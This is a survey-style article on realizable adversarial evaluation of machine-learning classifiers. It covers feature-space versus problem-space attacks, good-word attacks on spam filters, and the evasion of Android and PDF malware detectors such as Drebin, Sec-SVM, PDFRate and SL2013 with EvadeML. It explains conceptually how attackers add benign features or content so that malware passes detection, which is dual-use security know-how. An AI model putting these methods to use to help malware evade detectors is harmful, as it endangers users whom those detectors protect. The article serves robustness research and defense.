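# Realizable adversarial evaluation in malware detection, text classification and other non-image domains

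## Evasion attacks and how robustness is measured

Realizable adversarial evaluation tests a machine-learning classifier only against attacks that someone could actually carry out. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, malware or harmless software for a file, and "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. It learns its rules from labelled examples. Because it works on numbers, each input must first be converted into a list of numerical features. An attacker can search for a change to those numbers that produces a wrong answer. Outside computer vision, the attacker also needs a usable input with the changed features: a program that still works, a sentence that keeps its meaning, or traffic that a network would carry.

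The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates them by when they happen. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data or the model during training. Evasion attacks happen at test time, when the attacker controls only the input. The altered input is usually called an adversarial example. The definition of success depends on the task. Much image research counts any wrong label as a success, but a malware author needs a malicious program to pass as benign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the opposite error, a benign program classified as malicious, may be of no interest.

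Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input pushes the output furthest towards an error. A black-box attacker has no such knowledge and usually submits inputs and observes the outputs, which may include a confidence score or only the final label. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know, for example, which features the model uses but not the weights it gives them. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and treats white-box attacks as a worst case. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defenses against white-box attacks, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping a design secret.

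### Success rates, robust accuracy and their limits

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after they are attacked. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of 15 attacks and 16 defended image models, computes it this way. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, do the same for malware, measuring the share of detected malware that the model classifies as benign after the attack. Without the restriction to correctly classified inputs, the rate would also include the model's ordinary mistakes.

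Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give the strict version. Take an input x with correct label y, and a set Δ of changes that the attacker may make. The input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model outputs y for x + δ, for every δ in Δ. Since making no change is always allowed, the two measures are linked:

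attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model in the RobustBench catalogue for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. This gives an attack success rate of (93.6 − 75.28) / 93.6, or about 19.6%.

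The strict definition is hard to apply because it covers every allowed change. For the usual sets of changes to images, Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody computes it for models of useful size. Researchers instead run attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. An attack can find failures but cannot prove that none exist, so this count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. To limit this error, Croce and colleagues run the same ensemble of four attacks on every model in their leaderboard and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Certification methods prove, for some inputs, that no allowed change can alter the predicted label. This gives a lower bound, which is often well below the true robust accuracy.

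The best-known defense is adversarial training, or hardening, in which the developer attacks the model during training and adds the resulting examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. This usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs somewhat. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. The best ordinary model of any architecture reaches 99.5% accuracy.

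### The image convention

All of these figures depend on Δ, and image researchers nearly always define it by distance. They write the difference between the original and the altered image as a vector, with one entry for each colour value of each pixel, and require its length to stay within a perturbation budget ε. Three measures of length are common:

- l_0 is the number of entries that changed.
- l_2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
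- l_∞ is the largest change to any single entry.

On CIFAR-10 the standard l_∞ budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard l_2 budget is 0.5, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to change one value by half its range, or could change every value by about 0.009. Accuracy at one budget may be a poor guide to accuracy at others, which is why *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots accuracy over a range of budgets.

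The convention assumes that the attacker can set each pixel independently, and that a small distance means the altered image looks the same as the original, so the correct label cannot have changed. Both assumptions are reasonable for image files. If an attacker adds 5 to the red value of one pixel, the result is still an image, and no other pixel has to change.

For programs, unlike images, the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the result still works. A Windows program begins with the letters MZ, and Windows will not run it if even one of those two bytes is changed. Yet someone can add thousands of bytes of code that never runs, and the same program can behave exactly as before.

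For sentences, too, l_0 distance is a poor measure of whether the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to "I would recommend this hotel" gives an l_0 distance of one, counted in words, but it changes the correct label, so a classifier that now outputs "negative" is right. A good paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

Network traffic is hard to alter realistically because its features depend on one another. Traffic classifiers often use summaries of a connection, such as its packet and byte counts. Suppose a connection has 10 packets and 1,200 bytes, and an attack designed for images raises the packet count to 40 without changing the byte count. Every packet of ordinary TCP traffic over the internet carries at least 40 bytes of headers, so 40 packets need at least 1,600 bytes, and the altered record describes traffic that cannot exist. NIST cites two studies of security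 classifiers in which attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, produced infeasible examples when the data had to satisfy constraints.

Some researchers doubted the convention for images as well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defenses studied a toy game unrelated to any specific security problem. One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers will accept a cropped picture or a large border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change invisible. Gilmer and colleagues proposed describing attackers by what their changes must preserve. Some attackers must preserve the exact appearance of a given image and others its content, while a malware author must preserve only the payload,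 so human perception may not matter.

Carlini and colleagues accept that l_p budgets match real threats poorly, but they defend their use. They write that robustness within a small budget does not imply robustness against realistic attacks, but that a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This follows if the realistic attacker can make every change that the l_p attacker can, since robust accuracy cannot rise as Δ grows. That condition roughly holds for image files but not for programs or traffic records, because many of the feature vectors within the budget correspond to no real object. A model that fails only on those vectors has no weakness that an attacker can use. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the missing requirement that an adversarial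 feature vector correspond to a real object.

### Good words and spam filters

Evasion research began with attacks that happened to be realizable. NIST dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004, nine years before researchers developed the gradient methods that now dominate work on neural networks. By then, spammers had learned to leave the advertisement unchanged and add words that are common in legitimate mail.

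This works because of how the filter scores messages. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, a spam message has a sum of 6.0 and the threshold is 2.0. The word "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail, so its weight is ln(0.01/0.04), or about −1.39. Adding three words of that weight, without removing any of the original advertisement, lowers the sum to 1.84, and the message goes through.

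In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get blocked spam through a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter fits its weights directly to separating the two classes. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

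A spammer without access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. A spammer who can send test messages does better than that, by adding words to a message that the filter only just blocks and checking which ones get it through. The table shows how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

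| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test messages, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test messages, best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Higher accuracy on ordinary mail did not mean greater robustness here. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was more vulnerable to an attacker who could send test messages, because it gave some words very large weights.

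Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. When spammers added up to 100 words per message from a list of 1,000 of the best good words, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter nearly 100% less. After retraining on attacked messages, both returned to roughly their original performance. This was adversarial training, though not under that name. It works only as long as the filter's owner retrains faster than spammers can find new words, and Lowd and Meek said they were assuming and hoping that the owner would.

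In an experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), adding one good word to each spam message lowered the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter from 0.886 to 0.761 and raised the share of missed spam from 0.19 to 0.50, though the last figure varied a lot between repetitions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that research on spam evasion focused mainly on good words for years. It extends the tests to deep-learning filters and to changes of characters and whole sentences.

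The same weakness turns up in malware detection. Many detectors reduce a program to a set of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls, much as a spam filter reduces a message to a set of words. Herzog and colleagues tested attacks that add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to malicious Android apps. Against ordinary detectors, an attacker who picked fragments blindly succeeded 62.3% of the time on average, and a white-box attacker 96.4%. They calculated these rates from each fragment's recorded effect on an app's features, so the rates hold only if an app with that many additions still runs. Monotone detectors, whose malware score can never fall when an attacker adds something, resisted all of these attacks but usually performed worse on unmodified apps.

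### Overstated and understated robustness

Reported robustness is overstated when it is higher than what realizable attacks would show, and understated when it is lower.

The spam figures show how easily the first error can arise. The most strongly legitimate feature in Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.1329, so adding five words can lower a score by at most 0.66, which is too little for the median blocked spam to get through. An evaluator who adopted a small budget from image research and allowed only five added words would report that most blocked spam stays blocked. Real spammers have no such limit, and with up to 100 added words, the filter let through 87% of the spam it had blocked. A weak attack, like a tight budget, leaves failures undiscovered.

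Counting attacks that nobody could carry out understates a detector's robustness. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious programs, and an attack finds evasive feature vectors for 81 of the 90. The attack success rate is 90% and robust accuracy is 9%. Now suppose only 27 of those 81 vectors correspond to programs that someone could build and that still do what the original malware did. If only those 27 count as successes, the attack success rate is 30% and robust accuracy is 63%. A buyer who relied on the first two figures might reject a useful detector.

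A single test can make both errors, for example by letting the attack delete code that the malware needs while limiting how much harmless code it can add. In that case, readers can't tell from the size of the budget alone whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

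## Feature space, problem space and the gap between them

An attacker can search for a classifier's mistakes in the problem space or the feature space. The problem space is the set of real objects that the classifier classifies, such as apps, documents, sentences or traffic captures. The feature space is the set of numerical vectors that the model takes as input. Searching the feature space is easier because an algorithm can follow the model's gradient there.

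Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) worked out when an attack that succeeds in the feature space also succeeds in the problem space. They presented their definitions and theorems in a conference paper, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version in a journal under the same title.

### Attacks in the feature space

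The feature mapping φ turns an object z into a feature vector x, so φ(z) = x. Take an invented detector for phone apps with three features, each equal to 1 if the app has the property and 0 if it does not. A means that the app sends text messages, B that it shows a map, and C that it asks for the phone's location. The detector computes

score = 2.0A − 1.5B + 1.2C − 0.8

and labels the app malicious if the score is above 0. A malicious app that sends text messages to expensive numbers, and has neither of the other properties, has the vector (1, 0, 0) and a score of 1.2.

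A model with several classes computes a score h_i(x) for each class i and outputs the class with the highest score. An attacker who wants the output to be class t tries to minimize

f_t(x) = max h_i(x) over all i ≠ t, minus h_t(x).

This is negative when t has the highest score. An attacker who wants a safety margin can aim for a value below −κ, where κ is positive. With only two classes, minimizing f_t means lowering the malware score.

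A feature-space attack adds a vector δ to x. The evaluator sets constraints on δ, which Pierazzi and colleagues call Ω, and they write δ ⊨ Ω for a change that satisfies them. The changes that satisfy Ω make up the set Δ in the definition of robust accuracy. The distance budgets of image research are one form of Ω. Malware researchers often set a lower and an upper limit for each feature instead, for example to let an attack add function calls but not remove them. The attack then solves

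δ* = argmin f_t(x + δ), subject to δ ⊨ Ω,

and succeeds if f_t(x + δ*) is below 0.

In the phone example, suppose Ω keeps A fixed, because the malware cannot work without it, and lets the attacker add B and C. The best change is δ* = (0, 1, 0), which adds the map. The score falls by 1.5, to −0.3, and the detector labels the new vector benign.

### Real changes and their four constraints

To carry out the attack, someone has to change the app itself. Pierazzi and colleagues call one such change a transformation T. It takes an object and returns a modified one, with something added, removed or both. An attack usually needs a sequence of them, **T** = T_n ∘ … ∘ T_1, applied from right to left. The result has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

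- Available transformations, written 𝒯, are the changes the attacker can make automatically. An attacker may be able to add code to a program, for instance, but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics, written Υ, is a set of tests that the original and the modified object must pass with the same result. For malware, a typical test runs both programs on the same input and compares what they do.
- Plausibility, written Π, is a set of checks, usually by people, that the object looks like a normal member of its kind.
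- Robustness to preprocessing, written Λ, covers steps that could undo the attack before the model sees the object, such as a noise filter for audio or a tool that strips unused code from programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by tests because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. A claim that an attack preserves function is therefore only as reliable as the tests. If the tests are too easy to pass, broken programs count as successful attacks, and the evaluation understates the detector's robustness.

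Pierazzi and colleagues' condition for preprocessing is A(**T**(z)) = **T**(z), which means that a processing step A leaves the modified object unchanged. Taken literally, this is too strict for audio. MP3 compression changes nearly every recording, yet they list an audio attack as robust to it. The attacker needs the model to still make the mistake after processing, which can be written as f_t(φ(A(**T**(z)))) < 0.

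Γ denotes the four constraints together. A problem-space attack looks for the sequence **T** that minimizes f_t(φ(**T**(z))) subject to **T**(z) ⊨ Γ. Γ is at least as strict as Ω because some requirements don't correspond to any feature. For example, an attacker may need to keep a program about as large as ordinary apps even though the detector has no feature for size.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe eleven attacks in these terms, six of which appear in the table. The last column lists side effects, which are feature changes that the attacker did not seek but had to accept.

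| Target | Available changes | How the attack preserves function or meaning | Preprocessing | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Added noise | Limit on loudness | Survives random noise and MP3 compression | None |
| Text classification | Changed characters and words | Similar characters, words of similar meaning | Not considered | None |
| Source-code authorship | Fixed set of code rewrites | Each rewrite preserves behavior | Survives removal of layout, such as tabs | Almost none |
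| PDF malware | Parts of the document added or removed | Test that malicious network activity continues | Does not survive removal of spurious features such as font objects | Almost none |
| Windows malware | Bytes added at the end of the file | Original code stays untouched | Does not survive removal of the added bytes | None |
| Android malware | Code copied from harmless apps | Added code never runs | Survives removal of redundant code | Yes |

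An attack without side effects can still be unrealizable. Someone who edits a sentence controls exactly which words change, but a swapped word may alter the meaning. If it does, the attack fails the requirement to preserve semantics.

### The inverse feature-mapping problem

The attacker in the phone example has the vector (1, 1, 0) and needs an app that maps to it. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it arises because φ usually cannot be inverted. Many objects can share a vector. For example, every app that sends text messages, shows no map and does not ask for the location has the vector (1, 0, 0). Other vectors correspond to no object. If the phone's operating system lets an app show a map only if the app asks for the location, then no working app has the vector (1, 1, 0), and the attack has found a mistake on an input that cannot occur.

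The difficulty of the problem depends on φ. In a neural network for images, the features form inside the model, and φ is differentiable even though it can't be inverted. An attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels and change those. Software that extracts features from programs typically parses files and checks whether a permission or function call is present. This process has no gradient, so the attacker has to edit the program, extract its features again and check the result.

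In the example, an attacker who adds the map must also add the request for the location. The app then has the vector (1, 1, 1) and a score of 0.9, and the detector still catches it. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned part of the change the side-effect feature vector η, so that

φ(**T**(z)) = x + δ* + η.

Here δ* is (0, 1, 0) and η is (0, 0, 1). In real programs, side effects can come from the parameters a function call needs or the libraries it depends on. The same addition can have different side effects in different programs. If the malware had already requested the location, adding the map would have had no side effects.

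Side effects can also help the attacker, because the gradient does not determine them and they can raise or lower the score. If harmless apps requested location access more often than malicious ones, C would have a negative weight, and the forced addition would lower the score further.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection, a step in numerical optimization that moves a point from outside the permitted region back into it. On a map of the feature space with malicious vectors on the right and benign ones on the left, the attacker starts on the right, inside a region that contains the vectors of valid objects. Following the gradient leads far to the left, to a point that satisfies Ω but lies outside this region. Building a real object moves the point back inside, and η is the distance and direction of that move. The region can consist of separate areas, and their drawing shows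 two.

The comparison is limited because projection in ordinary optimization is a calculation, often of the nearest permitted point. For programs, nobody can write a formula for the boundary of the permitted region, so the attacker has to build the program to find out where the point lands.

The picture helps explain why attackers may want a safety margin. If δ* is the best change that Ω allows, no realizable change within Ω can do better, so building the object can reduce the attacker's margin but not increase it. If the attacker stops just past the decision boundary, side effects can push the object back to the malicious side or further into the benign side, and it is hard to predict which.

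### How attackers search

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main ways to search for a transformation sequence. One, problem-driven search, starts from the object. It makes random changes and uses the model's responses to choose further ones. One attack on PDF malware detectors uses genetic programming, which repeatedly alters a population of files and builds on the more successful ones. An attack on source-code authorship attribution uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of code rewrites and explores the promising ones further.

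A gradient-driven search uses the model's gradients to calculate which feature changes would help the attack most, then uses an approximate inverse of φ to look for real changes that come close to them. One text attack in their comparison finds the most important words from gradients when it has access to the model, and otherwise by deleting each word in turn and observing how the score changes.

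The choice of search affects which mistakes an evaluator must watch for. If a problem-driven search works on real objects throughout, every score already reflects any side effects. A gradient-driven search can appear to succeed before anyone has built the object, so the evaluator must extract features from the finished object and classify it again.

### When a feature-space result carries over

Two theorems relate the existence of feature-space attacks to the existence of realizable ones. The first gives a necessary condition. A valid transformation sequence that makes the model output t can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω:

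there is a **T** with **T**(z) ⊨ Γ and f_t(φ(**T**(z))) < 0 *only if* there is a δ ⊨ Ω with f_t(x + δ) < 0.

To prove this, suppose a valid sequence succeeds, and let δ be the total change it makes to the features. The sequence satisfies Γ, which is at least as strict as Ω, so δ satisfies Ω. Since δ also makes the model output t, it is a successful feature-space attack.

The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. If a feature-space attack exists, and the attacker can realize every change that Ω allows, then a realizable attack exists too. In symbols, the added requirement is

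for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a **T** with **T**(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(**T**(z)) = x + δ.

This condition holds if, for each feature, a valid transformation can change that feature by any amount and leave all others alone. The attacker can then build δ* one feature at a time. Images come close to this, since anyone can set each pixel independently. The condition is stronger than an attack needs, because one successful and realizable δ would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require every successful δ to be realizable because the attacker may not know how to realize a particular one.

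A corollary covers the common case in which only some features can be changed without side effects. If the attacker searches only those features, any attack that succeeds in feature space also succeeds on a real object.

Both theorems are easier to apply as statements about sets. Let R be the set of feature changes that valid transformation sequences can produce. The necessary condition assumes that R lies inside Δ, so if no change in Δ fools the model, no real attack can. The sufficient condition requires Δ to lie inside R, so every successful attack in feature space can be carried out with real transformations. When neither set contains the other, a feature-space result alone can't show whether a real attack exists.

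In the formalization, R lies inside Δ because the evaluator derives Ω from Γ. An l_p budget does not come from Γ, so it can exclude changes that a real attacker could easily make. When it does, the theorem does not apply, and a failed attack under a tight budget is not evidence about attackers who ignore the budget. The theorem also covers only whether an attack exists, not whether a search finds one.

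### One detector, two errors

The phone example shows what goes wrong in each direction. With A fixed, the attacker has four vectors to choose from, including the original:

| Vector (A, B, C) | Change | Score | Detector's label | Can a working app have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | None | 1.2 | Malicious | Yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | Map | −0.3 | Benign | No |
| (1, 0, 1) | Location | 2.4 | Malicious | Yes |
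| (1, 1, 1) | Map and location | 0.9 | Malicious | Yes |

The feature-space attack succeeds, and an evaluator who stops there reports that the detector fails on this app. But no working app has the only vector that fools the detector, so the report understates the detector's robustness. The sufficient condition fails because Ω allows this vector. The evaluator could find the error by adding the map to the app, extracting the features again and comparing the new vector with the planned one.

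Now suppose we leave out the map and give the detector many additional features that are common in harmless apps, each with a weight of −0.05. The attacker can add any of them to an app without side effects. An evaluator who allows only one changed feature finds that the score falls to 1.15 and reports that the detector is robust. With 20 changes the score is 0.2 and the detector still catches the app, but with 30 it is −0.3 and the app gets through. Every change in this test is realizable, but the budget excludes most of what a real attacker could do. The necessary condition no longer applies, and the evaluation overstates the detector's robustness.

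The limit of 20 changed features comes from work on Android malware by Grosse and colleagues, which Pierazzi and colleagues criticize for imposing it. Pierazzi and colleagues also found a related error in the evaluation of Sec-SVM, a hardened version of the Android malware detector Drebin. Both detectors add up weighted features, as the invented one does, but Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. This makes Sec-SVM look robust when robustness is measured by the number of changed features. But an attacker who copies code from harmless apps can add the extra features with little effort, and Pierazzi and colleagues reported evading both Sec-SVM and Drebin.

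Researchers can avoid overstating robustness by deliberately making Δ larger than R. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) do this in *PAD* when they train a malware detector against attacks. They represent the dependencies between features as a directed graph, in which an arrow could run from the map to the location request. During training they ignore the arrows and limit the changes to each feature, but not the total number of changes. The attacker in training can therefore make every change that respects the dependencies and many that do not. A detector that withstands the worst change in this larger set also withstands the worst realizable one.

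This argument holds for the true worst case, which a search can only approximate, and it depends on the limits for each feature being wide enough. A detector trained this way must also resist vectors like (1, 1, 0), which no attacker can produce, and Li and colleagues accept that this may reduce accuracy on ordinary apps. Another way to test a detector is to stay in the feature space but hold fixed the features that malware cannot lose, known as conserved features. Researchers have tried this on PDF malware.

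### How much side effects matter

Researchers disagree about how much side effects change the results of real evaluations. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) attacked detectors that use Drebin's features, such as an app's permissions, components, function calls and network addresses. They acknowledged that their limits on each feature did not capture dependencies between features. But in preliminary experiments, side effects barely reduced their attacks' success, because most of the features were independent.

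Their list of features makes this believable. Of the 10,000 features they kept, 8,619 describe app components. The only group they identified as depending on others was a set of 20 features for the permissions an app actually uses, which follow from the permissions it requests and the restricted functions it calls. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *PAD*, with a reduced set of Drebin features that excluded the ones an attacker could manipulate most easily. However, they give an example of a side effect that may favor the defender. An attacker can hide a function call with Java reflection, which looks up the function by name while the app is running. But reflection needs function calls of its own, and the detector has features for those too.

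Li and Li call this observation specific to the application, and it would be a poor guide to traffic records, where a higher packet count forces a higher byte count. Their experiment may also have missed some side effects, because side effects come from keeping an object valid and some of their modified apps were broken. Li and Li ran a sample of ten modified apps on an emulator and set aside two whose originals did not run either. Of the remaining eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. Repairing the five that failed might have required further changes to their features.

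Pierazzi and colleagues considered side effects important and hard to predict. They argued that when φ is neither invertible nor differentiable, and objects look very different from their feature vectors, it is generally infeasible to compute their exact impact in advance. In their own attack, they estimated it by inserting each fragment of harmless code into a nearly empty app and recording which features appeared. They had chosen each fragment for a feature typical of harmless apps, but they discarded it if its features pointed towards malware on balance. The map in the phone example is a milder case, because its dependency cancels most of the benefit.

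*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) tested these estimates by re-running the attack on 100 malicious apps, after repairing faults that had stopped most of the modified apps from being built. Against Drebin, the estimate was an average of 5.0 changed features per app, but the attack actually changed 20.7. Against Sec-SVM, the estimate was 13.3 and the actual figure was 26.6. The extra features came from code that the software tool imported because the inserted fragments depended on it. The attack still got every app past both detectors, so numerous side effects do not necessarily protect a detector, which fits what Li and Li found.

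Scano and colleagues also dispute that predicting side effects is infeasible. They put them into an encoding matrix E, with a row for each feature and a column for each available transformation. An entry is 1 if the transformation adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it does neither. The attacker's choice is a vector t, with a 1 for each transformation to apply and a 0 for each of the others. The features of the modified app are then

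x′ = x + Π(Et),

where Π keeps the result within the permitted values. If two transformations add the same feature, for example, Π counts it once. For a linear detector with weights w, the gradient with respect to t is wᵀE, which gives the effect of each whole transformation on the score, side effects included.

In the phone example, the column for adding the map has a 1 for B and a 1 for C, so its entry in wᵀE is −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3. Using only the weight of B would give a reduction of 1.5. With the correct value, the attacker can see that the map alone is not enough but still lowers the score more than any single harmless feature. Adding the map and 18 harmless features brings the score down to 0, where the detector no longer flags the app. Without the map, this would take 24 harmless features. In an example from Scano and colleagues, the side effect cancels the whole benefit, because hiding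 the feature that looks best to hide adds another feature that raises the score by as much as hiding the first one lowers it.

For nonlinear models, the attack applies a few of the most useful transformations, recalculates the gradient and repeats. On average, it changed 1.0 features against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. A pure feature-space attack needed just as many changes, even though it was run without accounting for side effects.

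The method works only if the attacker can estimate E reliably. Scano and colleagues could fill in E for Drebin by matching feature names to the components that each transformation changes. They also chose small edits with few side effects, such as adding a single permission or address. They agree with Pierazzi and colleagues that nobody can feasibly predict what the earlier attack's tool will import, because it copies whole pieces of software. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the two groups considering different transformations.

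A matrix with fixed entries cannot represent a side effect that appears only when two changes occur together, even for small edits. When Scano and colleagues have only an approximate matrix and find unexpected side effects, they apply the transformations one at a time and discard any that do not improve the result.

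## Feature-space attacks as stand-ins for real ones in PDF malware detection

Training and testing a detector against feature-space attacks takes much less work than using real ones, because nobody has to build and run thousands of files. The shortcut works if a detector hardened against feature-space attacks also withstands real ones. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They chose PDF malware detectors, for which other researchers had already developed attacks that produce working malware.

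### The object tree and two kinds of detector

A PDF file consists mainly of objects, such as numbers, text, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Following these references from a root object called the catalog gives a tree. The branch /Pages leads to the visible pages, and /OpenAction holds instructions that the PDF reader carries out when it opens the file. In many malicious PDFs, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader.

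Structure-based detectors use the paths in this tree as features. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) introduced the detector now known as SL2013. SL2013 has 6,087 binary features, one for each path that occurred in at least 1,000 of about 659,000 files. Its classifier is a support vector machine (SVM) that compares a file with labelled training examples and gives more weight to similar ones. Hidost, a later version, merges paths with the same meaning and has 961 features.

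PDFRate is a content-based detector that searches the raw bytes of a file for keywords and metadata, without using the tree. Its features include the file size, the length of the author's name and the number of fonts. Its developers documented 135 of its 202 features, and researchers who rebuild it use those 135.

Both kinds of detector rely partly on the habits of malware authors, who rarely bother to add fonts or metadata, and neither analyzes what the script does.

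### Early attacks

Šrndić and Laskov tested SL2013 in the feature space. They took the harmless file that the detector most confidently classified as benign and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious vectors. The number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30. They called this the strongest conceivable mimicry attack and described the classifier as almost immune to sophisticated attacks. But they had tried only one set of additions, and they had tried no deletions because they assumed that an attacker could not easily remove anything without breaking the malware.

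A year later, the same two researchers attacked PDFRate with real files. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), they inserted text into a part of the file that PDFRate reads but PDF software skips, so the malware kept working. This gave them control over 68 of the 135 known features. PDFRate had given nearly all of their 100 malicious files a score of 100%. The attacks lowered the median score to between 28% and 42%, depending on the method and what the attacker knew.

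One example shows the inverse feature-mapping problem. The attack's target vector had a file size of −426,760 bytes and an author's name that was 0 characters long but contained 11 characters. The file built from this vector was 26,782 bytes and had an 11-character author's name.

They also re-tested an attack that PDFRate's developers had tried only in the feature space. The attack gives the most important features random values typical of harmless files. It greatly reduced the detector's accuracy in the feature space but was ineffective with real files, partly because only five of the ten features involved could be changed. The feature-space test had therefore understated PDFRate's robustness to this attack, although other attacks evaded the detector easily.

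*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) then introduced EvadeML, which automates the search for working files and needs only the detector's score. It starts with a malicious file and makes 48 variants by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, using material from harmless PDFs. A sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with an old version of Adobe Reader, opens each variant and records whether it contacts the same internet addresses as the original. EvadeML discards variants that no longer do so, keeps those with low malware scores and changes them again, for up to 20 generations. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a later attack that needs no scores.

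Xu and colleagues reported evading both PDFRate and SL2013 with all 500 malicious files they tried. On one desktop computer, this took less than six days for PDFRate and about two for SL2013. For 162 of the files, a single edit that added pages from a harmless document was enough to evade PDFRate. In one example, the added pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43, mainly by raising the number of fonts from 0 to 70.

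Tong and colleagues found that the result for SL2013 was partly an error, because EvadeML had been computing the wrong feature vectors for this detector. After the correction, SL2013 resisted the attack on 16 of 100 files instead of none. The original mimicry test had still greatly overstated the detector's robustness.

### Hardening against the proxy

To test the proxy, Tong and colleagues hardened each detector with a feature-space attack and then attacked the result with EvadeML. The feature-space attack starts from a malicious vector x_M and looks for a vector x that minimizes

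Q(x) = f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²,

where f is the malware score and λ sets the price of changes. With binary features, the squared distance is simply the number of features changed. In most of the experiments λ was 0.005, so a change that lowers the score by 0.02 lowers Q by 0.015 and is worth making. The attack picks features at random, changes one at a time as long as Q falls, and repeats this from several starting points. It never checks whether a PDF with those features could exist. For hardening, Tong and colleagues ran the attack again after each round of retraining, until it found nothing new or reached a set number of rounds.

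For comparison, Tong and colleagues hardened a second copy of each detector on EvadeML itself, using variants of 40 malicious files. Without this copy, if the first one failed, they could not tell whether the features or the classifier made any defense impossible. They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table gives the robust accuracy on these files in percent. They tested two versions of PDFRate, one with the original numerical values and one with binary features that record only whether each value is zero. Both used an SVM instead of PDFRate's original classifier.

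| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | Not defined | 96 |
| PDFRate, binary | 100 | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

The feature-space attack was a poor proxy for EvadeML against the structure-based detectors. Hardening on it helped a great deal, but EvadeML still evaded SL2013 with 38 files and Hidost with 30. Hardening on EvadeML instead cut these numbers to 4 and 2, so the same features and the same kind of classifier could provide a good defense against EvadeML. An evaluator who hardened and tested SL2013 only in the feature space could easily have overstated its robustness.

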